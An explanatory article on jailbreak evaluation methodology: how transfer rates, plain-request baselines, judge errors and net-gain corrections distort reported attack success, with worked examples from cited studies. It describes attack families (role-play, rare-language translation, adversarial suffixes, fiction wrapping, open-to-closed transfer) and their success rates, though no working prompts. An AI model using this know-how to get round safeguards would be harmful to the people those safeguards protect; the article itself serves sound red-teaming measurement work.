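# Baseline compliance and denominators in jailbreak transfer rates

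## What a jailbreak transfer rate counts

A jailbreak transfer rate measures how often an attack that gets past one AI language model's safeguards also works on another model. Those safeguards come largely from training. After teaching a model to continue text, developers train it again to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse requests for harmful material. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the usual method as some mixture of fine-tuning on examples of safe answers and preference optimization, which pushes the model toward the answers that raters prefer. This training produces a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies harmful requests and declines them. Developers also train their models against known attacks, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as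 almost universal for state-of-the-art models.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, for instance by getting past its refusals. Familiar kinds include role-play, translating the request into a language that is rare in the training data, and adding odd strings of characters to the end of the prompt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but the rate is still relatively high, and people keep finding new methods.

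### Behaviors, prompts and judges

To measure this, researchers start from a list of harmful things that someone might ask a model to do. Each item, called a behavior, counts once no matter how many prompts ask for it. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) drew on the usage policies of four AI companies to compile 510 behaviors that break laws or widely held norms. *JailbreakBench* (2024) lists only 100, in ten categories, because a short list makes testing new attacks and defenses faster.

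The plain request is the harmful request as it appears in the benchmark. A jailbreak method turns it into an attack prompt by rewording it, wrapping it in a story or adding text to it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write an attack as a function τ that takes a plain request P and returns a new prompt τ(P). They allow τ to leave P unchanged, so an evaluator can treat the plain request as an attack and score it like any other.

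A judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance. It has to compare the response with the plain request and ignore the attack prompt, which often asks for something extra that is harmless in itself. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how badly a judge can get this wrong. They translated 50 requests into little-used languages and tried them on three models, which makes 150 cases. A judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases counted 144 as harmful compliance. A trained classifier counted 94, and a language model counted 4 when instructed to check how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read one model's 50 final responses, they found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. The model had taken the prompt for a translation exercise,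 so these responses contained no refusal for the first judge to find.

More elaborate judges also make errors, and few people check them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with human verdicts on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general language models used as judges raised few false alarms, but the best caught only 65 percent of the harmful responses and the worst caught 6 percent.

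### Goals and attempts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases that the judge marks as successful, but papers differ on what a case is. Mazeika and colleagues count attempts. They define the ASR for a single behavior as the percentage of a method's N attack prompts for that behavior that get the target to comply. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any of up to K responses is successful, and divide by the number of requests, which makes the rate "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses". The standard rate in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) is also computed over requests, as the share of forbidden requests on which the attack succeeded.

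Chouldechova and colleagues hold that reported rates are shares of goals, which makes the name "attack success rate" (ASR) misleading. Their own introduction describes ASR as the fraction of attacks that succeed, which suggests how easily the two measures are confused. If an evaluator tries ten attack prompts on one goal and one works, the success rate is 10 percent of attempts but 100 percent of goals. When goals are counted, extra attempts can raise the rate but never lower it, so an evaluator who makes more attempts can get a higher ASR from the same attack on the same model. The two counts agree only when each goal gets one attack prompt and each prompt gets one response.

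### From source to target

A transfer experiment involves two models. The source model is the one used to create the attack prompt or first show that it works, and the target model is the one that receives the prompt afterwards. If they are the same model, Chouldechova and colleagues call this a direct attack. This literature also uses "transfer" for trying an attack tuned on one set of requests on a new set, but a jailbreak transfer rate concerns transfer between models.

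Transfer matters because an attacker can develop prompts on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and then use them on a closed model, which outsiders can only query through its owner's service. Some attack methods use a model's internals to search for a working prompt, and NIST notes that open-weight models provide access to these internals. The owner of a closed model can also watch for misuse and shut accounts, but nobody can easily monitor what people do with a model on their own machines, so the owner may see nothing until the attacker submits a finished prompt.

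*JailBound* (2026) developed its attacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and then tried them on other models with no further tuning. On Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded 16.1 percent of the time on one set of requests and 25.5 percent on another, an average of 20.8 percent. They succeeded much more often on several open models outside the Qwen family. Defenders could use transfer too. If prompts that jailbreak a large model tend to jailbreak a small one as well, defenders could test incoming prompts on the small model before the large one answers them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines this possibility.

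### A rate as an estimate

Most readers take the 20.8 percent figure as a sign of how exposed the target is, or of how good the attack is, and not just as a result for those particular prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this inference needs defending, and they compare it to one drawn from a medical trial. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive and 40 percent of patients on the old one. Those percentages accurately describe the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about other patients, and it uses the percentages to estimate survival rates in the wider population, which nobody observed. Statisticians call such a quantity an estimand. Now suppose the 65 percent is survival after two years and the 40 percent is survival after three. The two estimands are then different kinds of quantity, so comparing the percentages would not show which treatment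 is better, even in a larger trial.

For a jailbreak, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds. Defining it means choosing a criterion of success, the population of harmful requests that the benchmark's list is supposed to represent, the conditions of the attack (including whether the source and the target are the same model), and a rule for combining the verdicts on single attempts into success or failure on a behavior. Two rates can be meaningfully compared only if their estimands are comparable, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. They also require measurement validity, meaning that each rate has to be a sound measurement of its own estimand.

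Their main example of incoherence comes from *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), which compares two attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The paper's own attack, which varies only the settings under which a model picks its words, had a success rate of 89 percent. An attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request had a success rate of 31 percent. But for each request, the first attack drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and selected the most promising one, while the second drew a single response. If a model complies with a request one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one compliant response in 392 independent draws is 98 percent. Some of the gap between the two rates may reflect a real difference between the attacks, but these numbers aren't enough to tell how much.

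Failures of validity are harder to spot, since the two rates can have the same definition. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. For one response per request, the ASR comes out on average at

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two models both have a true success rate of 50 percent and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge overcounts successes on one model and undercounts them on the other. Transfer experiments are open to this error because they always involve more than one model and usually one judge. In practice, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance,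 which rarely happened with other models.

### One table, three figures

An invented example makes the problem concrete for transfer. An evaluator takes 100 behaviors and makes one attack prompt for each on a source model. For every behavior the evaluator then records three yes/no outcomes, each from a single response:

- S: the source answers the attack prompt.
- B: the target answers the plain request.
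- T: the target answers the attack prompt.

"Answers" means that the judge counts the response as harmful compliance. The 100 behaviors fall out as follows.

| | B and T | B only | T only | Neither B nor T | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S yes | 14 | 2 | 16 | 28 | 60 |
| S no | 2 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 40 |

The top left cell, for instance, holds 14 behaviors for which the attack prompt worked on the source and the target answered both the attack prompt and the plain request. Each behavior has only one attack prompt here, so counting prompts gives the same result as counting behaviors.

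The raw transfer rate counts every behavior on which the target answered the attack prompt, whatever happened on the source. That gives 14 + 16 + 2 + 4 = 36 out of 100, or 36 percent. The source-conditioned transfer rate uses only the top row, where the attack prompt worked on the source, on the view that a prompt that never worked there has nothing to transfer. The target answered 14 + 16 = 30 of those 60 attack prompts, or 50 percent. The net gain measures only what the attack adds. The target answered 14 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 20 of the plain requests with no attack, so the net gain is 36 minus 20, or 16 percentage points.

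All three counts are correct, but they estimate different quantities. For a behavior drawn at random from the population that the list represents, the first figure estimates P(T), the second estimates P(T | S), the probability of T given S, and the third estimates P(T) − P(B). Comparing 50 percent from one paper with 36 percent from another is the same mistake as comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. It makes one target look weaker than the other, even if both figures come from the same prompts on the same pair of models.

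*JailBound* reports a raw rate, the target's success rate on the attacks that the researchers had optimized on the source. This rate suits someone who expects an attacker to send every attack and wants to know how many succeed. Angell and colleagues call a jailbreak transferable if success on the source implies success on the target, so a rate based on their definition has to condition on S. It describes an attacker who tests prompts on the source first and sends only those that worked. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, compares results under attack with a baseline, which is the idea behind net gain. That comparison matters most where the target already answers many of the plain requests, as models do on some well-known lists.

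## Measuring how often the target answers the plain request

The target in the invented table answered 20 of the 100 plain requests, a plain-request rate of 20 percent. An evaluator measures this rate with a control run, which repeats the attack experiment with only the attack removed. If the two runs differ in any other way, the gap between their rates will include the effect of that difference.

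### The control run

The evaluator sends each benchmark request to the target unchanged. This control run uses the same target version, system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), decoding settings, response length limit, judge and number of attempts as the attack run.

The version matters because companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August 2026, only one of which had a fixed version. A later run on the other eight would measure whatever the provider was serving by then. An evaluator who sets a plain-request rate from an older paper against a new attack rate may be comparing two different models. Doing both runs within the same few days is safer.

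Some attacks change the system prompt or add invented earlier turns to the conversation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the system prompt and earlier turns among the parts of a model's input that an attack can manipulate. These changes are part of the attack, so the control run omits them and uses the system prompt the target would have had without the attack.

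Temperature, the best-known decoding setting, makes a model's word choice more random as it rises. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature on Llama 2 7B, single responses to plain requests counted as harmful more often, but the 13B version barely changed until the highest temperatures. Newer models also have a reasoning level, which sets how much they reason before answering. Higher levels generally make a model harder to jailbreak, according to Timm and colleagues.

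The limit on response length can distort the rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success rates fall as responses get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that extra text at the end makes a harmful response harmless, and suspect that judges make different errors on long responses than on short ones. If the limit is very low, a model that reasons first may have no room left to answer, because its reasoning counts toward the limit. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini returned no visible text when the limit was below 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A careless evaluator could count those empty responses as refusals.

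Hosted models often have filters that block requests before they reach the model. These blocks count as refusals in both runs, since the user gets no answer either way, but the evaluator should log them separately. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, filters blocked every plain request sent to Claude Fable 5. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they blocked nearly all the requests about biological weapons and none of those about cyberattacks. A plain-request rate of zero can therefore result from the filter and be little evidence of how the model itself would respond.

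### Bare requests and padded ones

An attack prompt is usually much longer than the plain request. In Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, the plain requests average 15 tokens, while ready-made jailbreak prompts from the internet average 677. The added length alone might change the response. Padding the plain request with harmless text to the same length would test that, and seems a more careful comparison than using the plain request alone.

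Harmless additions can also change the rate. Jordan studied a persuasion technique in which the user asks for something excessive, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. The final request was always one of 60 opinion questions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. In one condition the models got this question alone, and in another they first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall.

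The choice of baseline reverses the result for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model answered 29.8 percent of the questions when asked directly, 13.8 percent after refusing a larger request, and 0.3 percent after the harmless warm-up. Having the model refuse a larger request first lowers compliance by 16 percentage points compared with asking directly, but seems to raise it by 13.5 points compared with the warm-up. The choice of baseline would have changed the conclusion on five of the nine models.

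Jordan's warm-up was a separate turn rather than padding, and the questions were not harmful requests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to jailbreaks. But the effect still shows that an evaluator can't assume a harmless addition is neutral. Different padding might also give a different baseline, and there is no obvious way to choose the padding.

The bare request is the right control for measuring net gain, because an attacker who doesn't use the attack can simply ask. A padded request is worth including as a third run, to test whether the attack's particular wording matters or any added text would do. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which the evaluator randomly changes the request at each attempt. If an attack does no better than these random changes, its design contributes little to its success.

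### No-attack rates on 160 requests

Chu and colleagues drew 16 categories of violation from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and compiled ten requests for each, 160 in all. They took some requests from older lists and generated others, and two people checked that each request violated its category. They sent the requests to eight models without any attack, and GPT-4 judged the responses. Llama 2 7B answered the fewest plain requests, 31 percent, and Vicuna 7B answered the most, 52 percent. GPT-4 answered 38 percent.

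The rates by category, averaged over the eight models, vary far more. They run from 6 percent for hate and harassment to 94 percent for a category called AI usage disclosure, with adult content at 83 percent, political activities at 86 percent and impersonation at 88 percent. Six categories have rates of 78 percent or more and together account for over three quarters of all compliance. The other ten average about 15 percent.

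Chu and colleagues took the figures as evidence that none of the models fully resists harmful questions. Chouldechova and colleagues doubted this after reading the requests. The adult content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how paid adult websites work, and answering these doesn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

They checked each of the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied when Chu and colleagues did their study. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Only one request, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly break the policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

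Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something and leave out the details it would need to do it. Llama 3 answered some by asking for those details and others with generic templates, and it refused the one clear violation. The 86 percent is therefore weak evidence of how readily models help with prohibited campaigning. These verdicts cover only one of the 16 categories, so they don't establish how many of the 160 requests are harmless. That number also matters for Chu and colleagues' transfer results, which rest on the same list.

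### Permissive targets and harmless requests

The plain-request rate may be high because the target is permissive, meaning it answers requests it should refuse, or because the requests are harmless and should be answered. An evaluator can't tell which from the rate alone, but can check in several other ways.

The best check is to read every request before looking at any responses and ask whether a full answer would break a written policy. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organization FAR.AI, had two outside experts rate each of 180 technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They judged whether the request made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and whether someone could make it sound benign without changing its content. The researchers avoided requests that are harmful only because of a stated purpose, such as how to get a gun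 to shoot a crowd, because the person asking can leave the purpose out. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where industry uses many of the same materials and procedures.

Whether a model answers a request depends more on what it asks for than on its topic. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four tries. These requests came from the milder public lists, not the ones for clearly harmful requests. Still, the result suggests that a list can cover alarming topics and consist largely of questions that a model has no reason to refuse.

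Another check is to compare several targets on the same requests. If almost every model answers a request, it is probably harmless, although the models could share a weakness. If one model answers and the others refuse, that model is probably permissive. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues sent four flagship models the 180 technical requests and 180 others whose harmful intent was obvious, all as plain requests. They tried each request ten times and counted it as answered if any response passed their automated judges.

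| Target | Plain requests answered, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 |

Timm and colleagues also asked each target whether each request was harmful. The targets said yes in 1,439 of 1,440 cases, counting blocked questions as a yes. The one exception came from Grok 4.5, so for at least 14 of the 15 requests it answered, it had either called the request harmful or its filters had blocked the question. Together with the other models' refusals, this suggests that Grok 4.5 is permissive. A "safe" answer would be weaker evidence that a request is harmless, because a permissive model might also call a harmful request safe.

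If the target answered a plain request because the target is permissive, the request should stay on the list, since the answer is a real finding about that target. If it answered because the request is harmless, the evaluator should remove the request or rewrite it to ask for something harmful, and make the same change in every run and for every model. In the invented table, suppose 10 of the 20 plain requests the target answered are harmless and the other 80 requests on the list are all harmful. Removing the 10 harmless requests leaves 90, of which the target answers 10, so its plain-request rate falls from 20 to about 11 percent.

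All 100 requests need this inspection, not only the 20 that the target answered. A target may wrongly refuse a harmless request and then answer it under attack, which would add a false success to the attack's rate. Researchers should finish the inspection before they see the attack results, so that the results can't influence which requests they keep. They should report the rate both with and without borderline requests.

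### Plain-request rates for recent models

Chu and colleagues found rates of 31 to 52 percent, but the models they tested are now several generations old. The counts from July 2026 give rates of 0 to 4 percent, even with ten tries per request. All 17 answers were to technical requests that stated no harmful purpose, and none of the four models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests.

Better models can't account for the whole difference, because the lists also differ. Timm and colleagues took care to keep harmless requests off theirs, and they chose weapons and cyberattacks partly because developers have put the most effort into safeguards there. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which used a list covering 14 kinds of harm, reports much more variation. Across the models it tested, non-compliance was lowest for specialized advice, at 47 percent. For versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it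 was 50 percent for indiscriminate weapons and 100 percent in several of the most severe categories. Evaluators therefore can't borrow a general plain-request rate for recent models, and the control run has to use the same list as the attack.

### How the judge changes the rate

The rate also depends on who judges what counts as an answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to the three models untranslated and used the same three judges as in the translation test. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment with repeated attempts.

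| Target and responses per request | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, one | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B, one | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, 100 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Vicuna answers 30, 4 or 24 percent of the plain requests, depending on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues have no independent verdicts on the individual responses, so they can't say which figure is most accurate. If an evaluator measured the plain requests with the classifier and the attack prompts with the phrase search, an attack that had no effect would appear to raise the rate by 26 points, from 4 to 30 percent.

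False alarms distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a target answers 2 percent of plain requests, and a judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses but wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. By the formula for judge error given earlier, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7 percent, and almost three quarters of the flagged responses are harmless.

### Matching the number of attempts

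Repeated attempts raise the rate at which a target answers plain requests, just as they raise an attack's success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. The model answered 83 percent of them at least once, whereas Chu and colleagues had reported 31 percent for single responses. Only one of the 17 attacks in Chu and colleagues' study scored higher than 83 percent on this model, at 88 percent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges and 2.0 is a very high temperature.

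Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. With one response per request, none of their judges found any harmful compliance by Llama 2 7B. With 100 responses per request, the language model judge counted half of the requests as answered at least once. One of the researchers read the responses without formal criteria and estimated about 42 percent. The phrase search gave 100 percent, which means only that every request had at least one response without a stock refusal. Some of the responses were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

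Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 39.5 percent of the time. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against people, the judges wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's harmless responses to attack prompts. At that rate, ten tries would produce at least one false alarm on 38 percent of requests. On plain requests, they wrongly flagged one response out of 360. Presumably a flat refusal is easier to recognize than the muddled responses that attacks often produce, so an error rate measured on one kind of response won't hold for the other.

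Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the plain request as many times as the attack, and also reporting the result for a single response. If the attack gets five tries, the evaluator reports results for the plain request with five tries and with one. Comparing the two shows how much of the attack's success comes from extra tries.

Calculating the share of requests answered at least once in K attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the measured single-response rate, saves money but gives too high a figure when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that the target never answers half of the requests and answers each of the others 20 percent of the time. The average rate is 10 percent, so for ten attempts the formula gives 65 percent. The true figure is 45 percent, because more attempts don't help with the half that the target never answers. Repeated responses also may not be independent. At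 its default settings, GPT-5.6 Sol gave Jordan exactly the same final reply in 23 percent of the pairs compared, so ten attempts on such a model can contain fewer than ten different responses.

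## Subtracting the plain-request rate

After a matched control run, the evaluator can subtract the plain-request rate from the success rate under attack. There is more than one way to make this correction, but each starts from the same four counts. This version of the invented table leaves out success on the source model because it isn't needed yet.

| | Target answers the attack prompt | Target refuses the attack prompt | All |
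|---|---|---|---|
| Target answers the plain request | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Target refuses the plain request | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| All | 36 | 64 | 100 |

### Three corrections

The net gain here is 36 − 20 = 16 percentage points, which also equals gains minus losses. Under attack, the target answered 20 behaviors that it had refused as plain requests and refused 4 that it had answered, so the difference is 20 − 4 = 16.

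The rescaled gain divides the net gain by the room left for improvement. The target already answered 20 plain requests, so an attack could add at most 80, and 16/80 is 20 percent. In symbols, the rescaled gain is

(P(T) − P(B)) / (1 − P(B)).

Entomologists call this Abbott's formula. Abbott (1925) used it in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* to allow for insects that would have died anyway. If 36 percent of sprayed insects die and 20 percent of unsprayed ones do, then by this formula the spray killed 20 percent of the insects that would otherwise have lived.

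The refusal-only rate excludes the 20 behaviors that the target answered when asked plainly. The attack worked on 20 of the remaining 80, or 25 percent.

The rescaled gain and the refusal-only rate would be equal if the attack had not turned any answers into refusals. Abbott's formula assumes no such losses, which is reasonable for insects because spraying doesn't save an insect that would have died anyway. An attack prompt, however, can cause losses, because the target model may detect the jailbreak wording or the rewording may garble the request. In the table, the 4 losses account for the whole gap between the refusal-only rate of 20/80 and the rescaled gain of 16/80.

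Unlike an entomologist, who can't observe the same insect both sprayed and unsprayed, an evaluator can send the same request with and without the jailbreak and count the losses. This requires a record for each behavior. The totals alone, 20 and 36, are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 losses, so they only narrow the refusal-only rate to between 20 and 45 percent.

Unlike net gain, the refusal-only rate can also average above zero for an attack that has no effect. Suppose that, with or without the attack, the target answers each of 40 requests half the time and never answers the other 60. Each run then produces 20 answers on average, so the net gain averages zero. But the 80 plain refusals include about 20 requests that the target refused only by chance. It will answer about 10 of those in the attack run, which gives a refusal-only rate of about 12.5 percent. The evaluator can estimate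 this floor by resending the 80 refused requests without the attack.

Chance gains and losses also cancel in the rescaled gain, but it is hard to interpret when the baseline is high. In Chu and colleagues' transfer experiment, the targets answered 94 percent of the plain requests about AI usage disclosure and 78 percent of the attack prompts. The net gain was −16 points and the room left above the baseline was 6 points, so the rescaled gain is −267 percent, which can't be read as a share. Net gain is the better default for most purposes.

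### Ratios near a zero baseline

Another option is to divide the rate under attack by the plain-request rate. In the invented table, the attack makes the target answer 1.8 times as often. This ratio is easy to understand, but it is unreliable for targets that refuse almost all plain requests, as most current flagship models do.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1 of 360 plain requests in the July 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues. If an attack got it to answer 36 of them, the ratio of attack answers to plain answers would be 36. If the model had happened to answer 2 plain requests, the ratio would be 18, and if it had answered none, the ratio would be undefined. The net gain would change little, from 9.7 percentage points to 9.4 or 10. One answer in 360 is compatible with a true plain-request rate between about 0.01 and 1.5 percent (a 95 percent interval), so the true ratio could be below 7 or above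 1,000.

### ΔASR and the rule of setting negatives to zero

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) reported net gain as ΔASR in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They were testing a claim by Zou and colleagues (2023) that triggers found on a few models also work on many others. Triggers are strings of characters that make a model comply when added to a request, and Zou and colleagues had found theirs with an automated search. Meade and colleagues defined ΔASR as the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, and set any negative value to zero. They subtracted the baseline because a success rate alone doesn't indicate whether an attack is effective.

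They took three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used successfully, found three triggers on each group, and tested the triggers on 13 open models with 25 requests. A trained classifier judged the responses. The triggers transferred inconsistently. Those from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found on Vicuna models alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The average ΔASR was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had gone through preference optimization. Searching for triggers on the six preference-optimized models didn't help, and triggers didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

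Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, when they used Zou and colleagues' judge, which looks for refusal phrases. Their work therefore didn't show that the earlier measurements were wrong. All 13 models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but the metric is still usable.

Setting negative differences to zero, or clamping, presumably seemed natural because an attack that lowers compliance is not a jailbreak. Clamping did not affect the three zero averages above. Those three models were among seven of the 13 that answered none of the benchmark's plain requests, so their rates could not fall. A ratio would also have been undefined for those seven. Clamping could matter for the other six, especially Koala-7B, which answered 32 percent of the plain requests.

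When the baseline is above zero, clamping negative gains to zero hides losses and also makes noise look like gains. An attack with no effect will have a measured gain above zero about half the time and below zero the other half. Clamping removes the negative errors but keeps the positive ones, so the average is positive. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 5 points, the average clamped gain will be about 2 points, however many results the evaluator averages.

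Clamping negative values to zero would make a technique that lowers the success rate look the same as one that has no effect. Timm and colleagues assembled attacks at random from a pool of techniques, some of which had a negligible or negative effect on success. Experts choosing from the same pool left many of these out, and their attacks worked better on every model.

### Chu and colleagues' transfer results

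Chu and colleagues used nine methods to make attack prompts on Vicuna 7B from their list of 160 requests, then sent the prompts to seven other models. Their transfer table includes a row for plain requests, so a reader can see how subtraction and clamping change real results. The results for DrAttack, which disguises the request, are as follows.

| Target | Plain requests answered | DrAttack prompts answered | Net gain (points) | Clamped gain (points) |
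|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 59% | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 30% | −1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 27% | −12 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 24% | −15 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 55% | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 51% | 13 | 13 |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 56% | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 39% | 43% | 4 | 8 |

DrAttack adds about 4 points on average to the plain-request rate and lowers the rate on all three Llama models, so its 43 percent overstates how well it transfers. Clamping doubles the average gain to 8 points. With 160 requests, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, treating the two rates as independent samples. The drop on Llama 2 could easily be chance, but the drops on Llama 3 and 3.1 probably aren't.

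DrAttack is far from the worst of the nine methods. Five methods average below the plain-request rate, as do 36 of the 63 combinations of method and target. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, every method does worse than the plain request. The average net gain over all nine methods is under 3 points, and clamping would raise it to almost 8.

Chu and colleagues noticed part of this, remarking that two of the methods and the Llama models fall below the baseline. They suggest that the Llama models may detect the unusual features of jailbreak prompts as well as the harmful request. But they also describe the transferred prompts as still effective, citing political activities, where the targets answered 73 percent of them. The targets answered 84 percent of the plain requests in that category, so the attacks lowered the rate by 11 points.

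The breakdown by category helps explain the small overall gain. The attacks lowered the rate in all six categories where the targets most often answered plain requests, from 84 to 68.5 percent on average. In the other ten, they raised it from 12 to 26 percent. For illegal activities, it rose from 3 to 24 percent.

Two of the six categories with losses are political activities and adult content, where Chouldechova and colleagues found that many requests are harmless or borderline. If the same is true of the other four, most of the losses are on requests that don't need a jailbreak. These losses wouldn't matter to an attacker, but they lower the net gain, so the 3 points probably understate what the attacks add on harmful requests. Subtraction therefore can't make up for a poor list of requests. Removing harmless requests before the experiment, as the control run already requires, would help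 more than any of the three corrections.

### Judge errors in a difference

Subtraction removes some judge error, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates in both runs. The formula for judge error given earlier can be rearranged as

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

If the TPR and the FPR are the same for plain requests and attack prompts, the FPR at the front appears in both measured rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

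measured gain = (TPR − FPR) × true gain.

Suppose the true rates are 20 and 36 percent, and the judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The measured rates are 22 and 35.6 percent, so the measured gain is 13.6 points, which is 0.85 × 16. A judge like this makes the gain look smaller, but it can't create a gain or reverse its sign. An evaluator who knows the two error rates can divide by 0.85 to recover the 16 points. The rescaled gain is less robust to judge errors because the false positive rate also affects its denominator. It comes out at 17.4 percent instead of the true 20.

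Equal error rates are a strong assumption, because attacks often change how the target writes. If an attack has no effect on harmful compliance but changes the judge's false-positive rate, the measured gain is

(FPR under attack − FPR on plain requests) × (1 − true rate).

Timm and colleagues found false-positive rates of 4.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro under attack and one in 360 on plain requests. At those rates, an attack that never worked on a target that never complied would still show a gain of about 4 points when measured from single responses.

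The effect can be much larger. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the translation attack on Llama 2 7B, the refusal-phrase judge counted 92 percent of the requests as successes and the language model judge counted 2 percent. Both judges scored the plain requests at zero, so the net gain after subtracting the baseline is still either 92 points or 2. Any judge can recognize the ordinary refusals that the plain requests got, but the attack changed the style of the responses, and only the language model judge could still score them accurately.

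In that comparison, the attack run had up to four responses per request, while the plain run had one. Another attack, which wraps the request in a fictional story, used one response per request in both runs. The judges disagree about whether the story attack helps on Vicuna 7B.

| Judge | Plain requests | Story attack | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 30% | 78% | 48 |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 0% | −4 |
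| Language model | 24% | 32% | 8 |

The classifier's −4 points amount to only two of the 50 requests. Still, sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between −4 and 48. The classifier scored the story attack at zero on all three models, while the language model judge scored it at 30 to 50 percent. The classifier may miss harmful content inside fiction, but without human verdicts on the individual responses this is a guess.

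*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supplies such verdicts for other attacks. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, plainly and under four attacks, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the responses. They found that attacks distort the target's writing in ways that mislead judges, and that false positives account for part of many attacks' measured success. The problem was especially bad for a method that samples many responses and keeps the one most likely to be harmful. They concluded that judges do slightly better than chance on average.

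People labeled only the responses that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted the budget. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to relatively hard cases, and a judge would do better on a full run that included the easy refusals. The labels can be used to estimate how many flagged responses are really harmful, but not how many harmful responses the first judge missed. The study's proposed correction multiplies the measured success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm. To correct a net gain, the evaluator would have to estimate that share separately for the plain run and the attack run, and the result would still leave out harmful responses that the judge missed.

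Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each target and each attack. They expect nonsense suffixes in particular to cause judge errors, since these may confuse the target into producing made-up answers that judges tend to flag. For a net gain, people would have to label a random sample of responses from both runs, including some the judge marked harmless.

### Standard errors and pairing

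Even with a perfect judge, the 16 points are an estimate from 100 behaviors. Its precision depends on whether the evaluator uses the fact that both runs cover the same behaviors. If the two rates came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

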